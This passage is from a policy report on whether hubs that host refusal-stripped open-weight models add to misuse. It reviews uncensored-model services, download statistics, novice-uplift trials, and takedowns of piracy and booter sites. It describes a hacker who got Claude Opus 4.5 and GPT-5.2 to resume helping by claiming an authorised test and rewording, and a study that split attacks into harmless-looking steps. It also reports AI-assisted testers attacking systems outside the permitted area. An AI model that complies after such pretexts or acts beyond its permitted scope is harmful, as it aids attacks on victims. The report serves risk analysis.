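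The network correctly classified 98.9% of models whose status was known, compared with 74% for a simple keyword match. But the known labels came largely from the makers' descriptions, so this test partly measures agreement with what the makers wrote. Lin and colleagues also ran a more convincing, direct check. They put 55 harmful requests to each model in a sample and confirmed that all 84 models the network had classed as uncensored were uncensored. These models answered only 69% of the requests on average, compared with 23% for the censored models in the sample.

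Lin and colleagues then looked for commercial services that used the models. Using online directories of AI services, they found 188 websites that appeared to offer unrestricted text generation. They could identify the models behind 65 of these websites, partly by watching network traffic, and 52 of those used openly available uncensored models. Among the 52, explicit role-play was offered by 37 and help with hacking or malicious code by ten. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users. Its operators had renamed two stripped models, apparently to hide the models' origin, and some of its users had written scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children.

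On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted finished applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots. The listings recommended 60 models in all, so a forum can partly replace a hub's search page. Some sellers claimed their tools ran on GPT-J, an early base model that never had refusals to remove. A base model was apparently enough for them, as the first premise of the argument against removal would predict.

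These cases show that people build abusive services on ready-made models, but not that the services would have failed without those models. A business with 14,000 users can probably find someone to strip a model. Its customers don't need to visit a hub, because the operator can download the model once for all of them.

Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs both searched largely for the names of published models, so neither could have found many people who stripped their own. A criminal who did so privately and kept quiet about it would not appear in either study. Their results therefore can't show how many people prefer a ready-made copy to making their own, which is the most important thing to know when estimating q (the share who would give up after a removal).

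### What a download count measures

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site's download counts measure requests for particular files, though many people read them as numbers of users. In most repositories, the counted file is a small one that describes the model's configuration. A request counts even if a program only checks the file's details without downloading it. In repositories that use GGUF, the usual format for compressed models on home computers, every model file counts separately, so copying a whole repository with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads.

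The count also includes repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures are "not deduplicated by user". If one person's program starts on a fresh rented machine every hour and downloads its model each time, it adds 8,760 downloads a year.

A model's all-time download total on Hugging Face can fall, so daily downloads calculated from it can be negative. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a June 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that one model's total had dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days. A Hugging Face staff member replied that this was a known issue.

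Other errors make the count too low. A program usually keeps a copy of the model on the user's machine, so a person may use it every day for a year after a single download. The role-play service with 14,000 users could have needed only one download per model. People can also share the files or get them from other sites. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found no download figures for 837 of its 8,608 repositories.

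For mainstream models, the counts are still a reasonable guide to relative popularity. Lambert and Brand found that the counts correlate strongly with other measures of use, such as traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The same check isn't possible for stripped variants, because hardly any run on such services. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025.

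The same study counted 43.1 million downloads across all its repositories, about 61% of them from five accounts. A single ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million. Both figures come from the same counter, so comparing them is more informative than either number alone, although automated programs may inflate the ordinary model's count more. The comparison suggests that stripped variants are a small part of what people download from Hugging Face.

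A large download total can also come from models that nobody stripped. The most-downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' collection is a base model, and at least six more of the top ten are unmodified base models or official releases. Together, these seven have about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total for all 11,598 models.

Hugging Face could estimate n, the number of people who would use a hosted variant, much better. It already sells large organisations detailed logs of requests for their own models, with each user's identity replaced by a code. From similar records, it could count the different accounts and internet addresses that requested any stripped variant in a given month, without identifying anyone.

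### Which services matter most

The evidence is strongest for **convenient formats**. Repackaged copies outnumber originals in both large surveys, and compressed copies make up 75% of Lin and colleagues' collection. Repackaging is largely automated, so the number of copies doesn't prove that people want them, but data on what people run also suggest demand for compressed formats. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, found that formats using about half a byte per weight made up 72% of the total, and the usual two-byte formats only 19%. Most of these servers were running ordinary models. At least 201 had standard instructions telling a model to ignore its safeguards, which is different from running a stripped model. However, stripped and ordinary models of the same size need the same memory, so the need for compression should be similar.

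*Uncensored AI in the Wild* offers some evidence against this, because it found that uncompressed models had the most downloads. But it counted any repository that didn't mention compression as uncompressed, and automated requests may have raised the download counts.

**One-step loading** may be one advantage of using a hub. 10a Labs' findings about Ollama support this, though they have other possible explanations. The findings also show that Hugging Face is not the only site that can provide one-step loading. A developer who gets a stripped model from Ollama's registry might not notice if Hugging Face removed its copy.

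There is less evidence that **search and labels** help. Lin and colleagues found that in 85% of the malicious services on the websites they examined, the model's advertised abilities matched what the service offered, so developers may have chosen models by their descriptions. But about 30% of all the models in the collection advertised explicit role-play, so some of the matches would have happened by chance. Developers could also have heard about the models on a forum.

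**Popularity rankings**, which sort search results by downloads or likes, should make popular models easier to find and so more popular still, but the evidence for this is correlational. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Models with many downloads had longer descriptions (a median of 451 words against 234), which may mean that good descriptions attract users, or that makers write more about models that already have users. Downloads and likes correlated only moderately (0.36), so a visitor's choice of sorting can change which models come first. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a higher place in the list causes more downloads.

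Stripped models have to be stored somewhere, but it doesn't have to be on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hubs as well. None of these studies measured whether malware scanning affects anyone's decision to download a stripped variant.

| Service | Evidence that it increases use | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|
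| Convenient formats | Fairly strong | Comparing the use of similar variants with and without a compressed copy |
| One-step loading | Moderate | Counting applications before and after a variant enters a registry |
| Search and labels | Limited | Checking which searches lead to downloads of stripped variants |
| Popularity rankings | Weak | Showing visitors the same models in different orders |
| Storage on this particular hub | Weak | Tracking downloads elsewhere after a removal |
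| Malware scanning | None | Asking users why they trust a file |

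## Does a ready-made variant make novices more dangerous?

How much more harm a beginner can do with a hosted variant depends on three effects that people often confuse. A capable model may help him more than a web search would. A model that never refuses may help him more than an official release would. A hub may also give him a stripped model that he would not otherwise have had. Only the third effect is the counterfactual harm of hosting.

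Suppose 100 beginners attempt some harmful task, and 5 would succeed with a web search, 15 with an official release and 17 with a stripped variant. A study comparing the stripped variant with web search would find 12 extra successes. Taking down the hosted variant would prevent two of those if everyone switched to the official release, and fewer if some people found another stripped copy. The controlled trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they measure something like the 12 extra successes.

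### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on biology took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One randomly chosen group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the web, while the other had only the web.

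Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. People with models also got further before failing. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

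So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected more, predicting that 27% of people with models would finish, against 12% of those without.

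According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain. A gain of that size is well above the top of Active Site's range.

The companies had switched off the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous biology, so participants already had fewer obstacles than the public. The models presumably kept the refusals they had learned in training, but these don't seem to have held people back. Participants struggled with manual technique, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A stripped model of the same generation would have made the same mistakes.

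### Biology without the bench

Models helped far more when the whole task took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 57 novices that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

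Novices with models were accurate just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the web, an increase of roughly 3.4 times. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, novices without them scored 10.4%, and experts without them scored 31%.

Models gave no advantage on one virology task, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53.4%, and people without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper made the task one of reading rather than searching. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right source, and a novice who already has it gains much less.

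*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Amazon tested whether one of its unreleased models improves non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The study recruited 527 people. One group used only public tools such as web search, another used the model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

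Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the effect was smallest for biological plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions of the written plans.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, describes the comparison closest to the one a hub needs, though it is also the smallest. Reflection tested whether its new open-weight model, Beam, would add to the risk from models that were already public. In the trial, 20 novices used either Beam or Moonshot's existing Kimi K3, and neither model gave them material help towards a biological weapon. Twenty people are too few to rule out anything but a large effect, and Reflection had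 a product to release. But the baseline was sensible, since a person who can't get one open-weight model will often use another.

### Breaking into computers

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a hacking trial, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of them with AI tools, attempted challenges such as exploiting flaws in an operating system. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the tools made no statistically significant difference and that people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with help.

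Sperisen and colleagues then compared people with AI agents available in April 2026 and concluded that the agents make offensive hacking possible for far more people, including people without special expertise. An agent can run commands and read the results itself, so a beginner no longer has to understand and carry out each instruction.

A later trial found a large effect, but its participants weren't beginners. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Each person had eight hours to attack the same simulated network. One member of each pair could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, through a coding agent.

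Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. When Yu and colleagues ran the model without a person, it found 22 weaknesses in the outer part of the network but never got inside. The best individual score came from someone working without AI. Fifteen people with the model also attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with two without it, so a novice using such an agent might do unplanned damage.

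| Trial | Participants and task | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without | Models with filters off and the web, against the web alone |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, biology on a computer | Over 17% accuracy with models, about 5% without | Ordinary models against the web |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, attack plans | Material help in one of four fields | An unreleased model against public tools |
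| Reflection AI | 20 novices, biological weapons | No material help from either model | A new open-weight model against an existing one |
| RAND | 157 people of varying skill, hacking | No significant difference | AI tools against none |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people with some experience, hacking | 65% reached the internal network with a model, 15% without | An official open-weight model against none |

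None of these trials compares a stripped model with its official release, or a hosted copy with a home-made one. But they allow a rough estimate of r, the fraction of the harm people could still do with a substitute, when the substitute is web search. If harm is proportional to success, r was about 0.3 in the Scale AI trial (5% divided by 17%), 0.23 in Yu's, and about 1 in Active Site's laboratory trial. Someone who loses a stripped variant can still use an official release, so their r would usually be higher than these figures.

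### Would refusals have stopped them?

In the Scale AI trial, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The figure is based on what participants wrote, so it may miss people who ran into a refusal and didn't mention it. Participants were also answering test questions rather than working on a weapon. Even so, if safeguards rarely got in their way, a stripped model with the same knowledge would have added little.

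Refusals seem to matter even less in hacking. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it would help with authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study named after the slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools, split eight attacks into steps that look harmless on their own. The ten models it tested, all from about mid-2025, rarely refused when given one step at a time.

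*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a real case that fits this pattern, in which a hacker broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research obtained his working files from a hijacked server. His technique was poor, and he even edited his CV on the same machine, which revealed his name. His prompts were often vague, and Claude filled the gaps by finding likely weaknesses, writing the code to exploit them and collecting the data.

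He told the models he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he toned down the wording, repeated that he had permission, and the model complied. A stripped model would have saved him about ten rewordings. Uren believes he could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine, but the official release might also be enough.

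Amazon's experience is the best evidence that safeguards can matter. After finding that its model helped people plan radiological attacks, the company trained it on adversarial examples aimed at that kind of help and updated its content filter. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their threshold. They don't separate the effects of the training and the filter, and only the training would protect a model that people can download. If an open-weight developer achieved the same result through training alone, stripping its model could restore the dangerous help, and a hosted copy would make that help available to people who couldn't strip the model themselves.

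Reflection gave 13 open-weight models the same set of high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 64.6% of the requests, and ten of the other models refused 35.9% or less. For most of these models, the official release already gives a novice much of what a stripped version would.

The trials may still underestimate how much refusals hinder the people who most worry counterterrorism specialists. Participants had a legitimate reason for asking and could state it, while a lonely, angry man may reveal that he intends harm and be refused.

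### How quickly the results date

Both biology trials used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. One of the researchers on Active Site's trial reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running, in an account published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026). He also warns that such trials may understate what models can do in practice, because people take time to learn how to use them. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to check.

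He proposes running large trials about twice a year, so that companies could strengthen their safeguards if a trial showed they needed to. This only works if the company can change the model after release, which it can't do with open weights.

Open-weight models have since overtaken the ones in the trials, at least on tests. Zhang's novices scored 41.3% on the pathogen test with the help of models. When Reflection ran a July 2026 version of the test, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The questions differ somewhat between versions, and Active Site's results show that a good test score may mean little at a laboratory bench. But the 2025 trials used weaker models than those now available to download, so they are limited evidence that current open-weight models are safe for novices.

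AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

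The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI cautions against applying the estimate to other fields. AISI also leaves open whether open-weight models will match the jump that closed models made in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 had not matched it in July. According to Adam Hadley's article for the Combating Terrorism Center, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average in joint British and American tests, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5.

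A beginner with a laptop can't run models of this size, and nobody has tested how much a small stripped model helps a novice. It would probably help less than o3 helped Zhang's participants in 2025, though small models are improving too. As models improve, the answers that official releases refuse to give are also more likely to be right, so stripping could add more even if official releases refuse no more often than before.

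### Terrorism and the search-engine objection

In a pilot of 27 models, Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs, tested the objection that everything dangerous is already on the web. For each prompt, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. The testers then graded how much the model's answer added. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine of them gave technically accurate, usable instructions.

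Two of the 27 models were stripped builds, so at least 13 of the 15, and at least seven of the nine, still had their safeguards. The test therefore mostly shows what ordinary models add to web search. It is weak evidence of how often they do so, because each model gave about 90 answers on all subjects and one was enough to put it among the 15. Hadley estimates more broadly that around a third of all responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search.

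Hadley thinks the objection is incomplete in any case, because it is limited to a single decisive disclosure. A model could also settle someone's doubts or correct a misunderstanding, and this kind of help might add up over a long conversation. He offers this as an argument, and a pilot of single questions couldn't test it.

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in CTC Sentinel (2026), by Hadley's account, that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that a stripped model on a private computer fits that description well. The capable models are not easy to run, though, so for now a terrorist who wants something cheap and simple is likely to open an ordinary chatbot.

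### What the known cases involved

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of more than 30 cases in which someone used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, describes them as public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The attackers in the linked deaths had used AI, but they might have killed the same people without it.

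Hadley doesn't say how many of the cases involved stripped models rather than ordinary chatbots, so the tracker can't show that stripped models have killed anyone. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence, but its evidence on stripped models is much weaker. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, reported the claim from a pro-ISIS chat room, but that claim is not evidence of an actual plot.

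Even a complete breakdown of public cases by type of model would be hard to interpret. A company that runs a chatbot can keep records of conversations, and police can ask for them. A stripped model leaves traces only on its user's machine, so investigators have to seize the machine and recognise the traces. Public cases would therefore tend to involve ordinary chatbots even if stripped models were common among attackers. But far more people use ordinary chatbots, so chatbots might also account for most of the actual cases.

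### Nathan Lambert's two assessments

Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights tested whether a powerful open-weight model would quickly lead to serious attacks. More than a month later, in early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that even if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden collapse. People who had warned of disaster had made a testable prediction, and he thought it was on course to be wrong.

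Researchers then disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, and people began to talk about "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence, and that he should have given more credit to people who had described the danger soberly. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

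Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site.

We can't learn much about stripped variants from either assessment. A wave of disclosures doesn't show which models people used to find the flaws, and defenders were also using AI to search for them. Even an attack that investigators had traced to GLM-5.3 might have involved the official release, which will often help if given a simple pretext. In early October, Lambert considered the absence of visible disaster evidence against the most extreme predictions. It was much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in ordinary crime, which might not show up in public reports for months.

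### What can be traced to a stripped model

The clearest link between stripped variants and abuse comes from the commercial services that Lin and colleagues traced to particular models. The researchers could identify those models because the operators had put them online. A novice who uses a stripped variant at home leaves no comparable evidence for outsiders to examine.

To blame a stripped variant for one person's crime, investigators would need records like the ones OALABS found, showing which model he used and what it did for him. They could blame the hub as well only if they knew where he got the file and what he would have done without it, which he might not know himself.

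A trial could test this more easily than a police investigation could. Researchers could give two groups of novices the same harmless stand-in for a criminal task. Both groups would have access to the web, official model releases and the public stripping tools, but only one could also download ready-made stripped variants. The difference in their results would measure what hosting adds, including the effect of people who give up and people who find another way. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, and a test confined to computers would need no laboratory.

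## What happens to access when a source is removed?

Nobody has run a trial to measure what hosting adds, so evidence on the give-up share, q, has to come from past removals. Hugging Face has restricted a few models, but nobody tracked what their users did next. Researchers have followed the removal of pirated films, cyberattack-for-hire services and a common painkiller much more closely.

### Removals on Hugging Face

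In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about his language model GPT-4chan, according to The Gradient. He had trained it on posts from an offensive board of the forum 4chan, then let it post there on its own more than 30,000 times. The argument about hosting it was much the same as for stripped models, although it wasn't one in the usual sense, because Kilcher had taught it offensive language rather than removing refusals.

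Hugging Face's chief executive joined that argument on GPT-4chan's page, in a thread titled *Decision to Post*. He wrote that after a lot of internal debate, the company had decided to keep the model if its description warned about its problems and the widget that let visitors try it in a browser stayed off. One user objected that the widget was the smaller danger, because anyone who downloaded the model could automate far more messages. Another pointed out that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face then quickly released a gating feature, which lets it control who can download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the company blocked downloads indefinitely.

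When someone complained in the thread that the files no longer loaded, another user replied with links to copies elsewhere. Anyone who still wanted the model could therefore find a replacement through the same page. Someone who was only mildly curious might have left when the download failed, but nobody knows how many people left or how many found a replacement.

Kilcher had challenged his critics to name a harm that his model, GPT-4chan, made possible and that older public models, or "a simple database of swear words", did not. A user answered that the model was exceptionally prone to producing abuse. In effect, they were disagreeing about r, the share of the harm that a substitute would still allow.

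A much larger removal is less well documented. One of the three accounts that produced most of the repackaged copies of stripped models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after March 2026. It had 936 of these copies, or 11% of the total. 10a Labs states that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

The claim is plausible, because the originals belonged to other accounts and would normally stay up. But the number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. A popular model may have dozens of copies, while an obscure one may have lost its only compressed copy. In that case, a laptop user would have to convert the original or ask another repackager to do it.

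10a Labs concludes that removing a maker's upload hardly reduces availability, because copies survive. But it also concludes that a few accounts do most of the repackaging, so losing some of them would affect a large share of the supply. The disappearance of the 936 copies could have tested the second conclusion, but 10a Labs doesn't report whether downloads or new applications fell afterwards.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker was still offering an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, as well as another stripped GLM-5.3 for users who accepted certain conditions. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive hacking and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why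 it had removed one model and left the others.

Removing this single copy probably left q close to 0, because anyone with the hardware to run the model could have switched to a near-identical one on the same site. Stokel-Walker had no figures on use before or after the takedown.

Some substitutes don't require a download. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped model from an established maker and sells access to it for 20 cents per million input tokens. Its customers don't need a powerful computer or knowledge of file formats, but they give up the privacy of running a model on their own machine. Another 110 applications on GitHub mention the messaging app Telegram, where stripped models can run as chatbots for people with no technical skill. Operators who already have the weights could keep such services running even if a hub removed the models. People who can strip a model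 themselves could probably still do so, since Weidmann told NPR he was preparing for hubs to take stripped models down.

### Blocking one piracy site, then many

In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The courts added 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The pirated films stayed online, and people could still reach the blocked sites through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. Removing stripped models from a hub would be similar, since copies and stripping tools would still exist elsewhere.

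Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three rounds with data from a company that tracks the browsing of paid volunteers. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people. They compared how browsing changed among people who had used the blocked sites heavily and among people who had used them little or not at all. Anything else that sent everybody to Netflix that winter, such as a popular new series, should have changed both groups' browsing in the same way.

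When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs, and their use of paid streaming showed no lasting rise. After the 2013 and 2014 blocks, people who had used the blocked sites visited paid streaming sites more than they otherwise would have, about 8% more in 2013 and 7% to 12% more in 2014. In 2014 they also visited the piracy sites that were still open less often.

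Danaher and colleagues considered two explanations. Blocking many sites at once might have frightened people, or it might have made pirated films too much trouble to find. The 2013 results favour the second explanation. Visits fell to the sites that store pirated files, but not to the sites that index torrents, which are files that users share directly with one another. Fear should have reduced visits to both. But the blocked sites included pages of links to the stored files, so losing those pages would have made those files in particular harder to find. This makes piracy a better guide to what happens with hubs, because a hub that removes a model also makes it harder to find without threatening the people who download it.

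The measured effects are small. The 2014 increase was about one extra visit to a streaming site per person every four to six months. Between 1.1% and 1.5% of affected people without a subscription appear to have taken one out because of the block. Neither figure is a give-up share, since people can stop pirating without paying for anything, or pay for Netflix and keep pirating. The fall in piracy itself would be more useful for estimating q, but Danaher and colleagues decline to quantify it. Heavy users were already visiting the open piracy sites less before the block, so the method probably exaggerates the fall.

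They also followed people for only three months after each round, and acknowledge that the effect may fade as users come to trust new sites. The 2013 result is less certain than the 2014 one because the tracking company released the 2013 data only for ten groups of users, not for individuals. In the most cautious test, the 2013 rise in legal viewing fell just short of statistical significance.

Danaher and colleagues cite two studies, each of an action against a single site. In one, a Dutch block of The Pirate Bay had no lasting effect on piracy. In the other, the closure of Kino.to, a German site that linked to pirated films, led to new sites of the same kind. Although these results seem to contradict the finding that blocking works, they agree with what happened in Britain in 2012 because each action targeted only one site.

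Their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, which covers a 2024 follow-up, quotes Danaher saying he is guaranteed the right to publish whatever he finds. The team's report that the 2012 block failed also counts in its favour, since the studios can't have welcomed that result.

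A hub could also leave the files up but make them harder to find. Danaher and colleagues cite an experiment by Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019) in which moving pirate links lower in a search engine's results led people to watch more films legally. If the same held for stripped models, hiding them from a hub's search page would have some effect even with the files still up.

### Closing sites that sell cyberattacks

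A DDoS attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, and many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have shut down booters both one at a time and in groups.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers, which booters mistake for exploitable machines, to count attacks. It estimated the expected number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for periods when the actual number was lower. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to study two later rounds of closures, with four separate sets of attack records.

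| Date | What closed | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The section of a hacking forum where booters advertised | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Webstresser, the largest booter at the time | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | 15 web addresses, with three arrests | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | 49 web addresses, belonging to about half of all working booters | 20% to 40% fewer | About 6 weeks |
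| May 2023 | 13 web addresses, mostly of booters that had come back | No clear change | None |

The forum's closure had the longest effect, although the forum launched no attacks itself. People used it to find, compare and discuss booters, much as they use a hub's search page and download counts to choose a model. The booters that advertised there could keep operating after it closed. The closure's effect is hard to isolate because police had arrested the operators of a major booter only weeks earlier, and Collier and colleagues are cautious about what caused each fall.

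The December 2022 operation hurt the sites it targeted but had little lasting effect on the total number of attacks. Of the 48 booters that police closed, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under a nearly identical address. The revived sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so customers must have been getting them elsewhere. Small new booters had opened, and the operation had left two large ones running that accounted for more than half of the attacks booters report on their own sites.

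Police closed 11 booters in a second round in May 2023, and all of them came back. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round had driven out the less committed operators and users, leaving people who were harder to discourage. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the study, argues that turning booters from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would itself be a win. That change would reduce the number of people involved, but the committed criminals may account for most of the harm.

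Police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a warning page, where the researchers recorded about 653,000 IP addresses. Of these, 75% tried only one of the seized sites. Vu and colleagues conclude that at least a quarter of users already knew of several booters. Some of the other three-quarters probably went straight to a booter that was still open, and some may have come only to see the police notice after reading about it. Trying only one seized site therefore doesn't show that a user gave up.

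The size of the effect is also disputed. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the four sets of records show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), which describes a rival study of the December 2018 closures, reports that one booter's new address was among the world's million most popular sites within three days. It concludes that the closures did not help victims, because the machines that carried the attacks probably stayed online. Collier and colleagues reply that the rival study did find a fall in attacks, though a smaller one than theirs, and that it covered too few months to adjust for seasonal changes.

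### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol, a painkiller that can be fatal in overdose, to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Anyone could still buy more by going to another shop, so the rule added effort without cutting off the supply. The rule also covered aspirin, to stop people from switching to it.

Deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales averaged 212 a year in the six years before pack sizes were limited and 154 a year in the six years after, according to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007). That is a fall of 27%. These figures come from Morgan and colleagues' *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, which also looked at trends in other fatal poisonings, which the limit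 could not have affected. It found little evidence that the limit had caused the fall.

Researchers still disagree about the effect of the pack-size limit. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* (2011) describes the limit as probably helpful in England and Wales, but notes that studies found no such benefit in Scotland, where the same rules applied. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (2025) attributes a 61% reduction in deaths and liver transplants by 2009 to the limit. This figure seems to combine two outcomes, so it can't be compared with the 27%. Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning.

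A high number of admissions doesn't prove that the limit failed, because smaller packs may lead people to take smaller overdoses even if just as many people overdose. Ireland introduced a stricter limit in 2001, and calls to its poisons centre over the next two years suggested that overdoses had become smaller. Removing a stripped model can't reduce harm in this way, because anyone who finds another copy gets the whole model.

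### Why the first removal may do nothing

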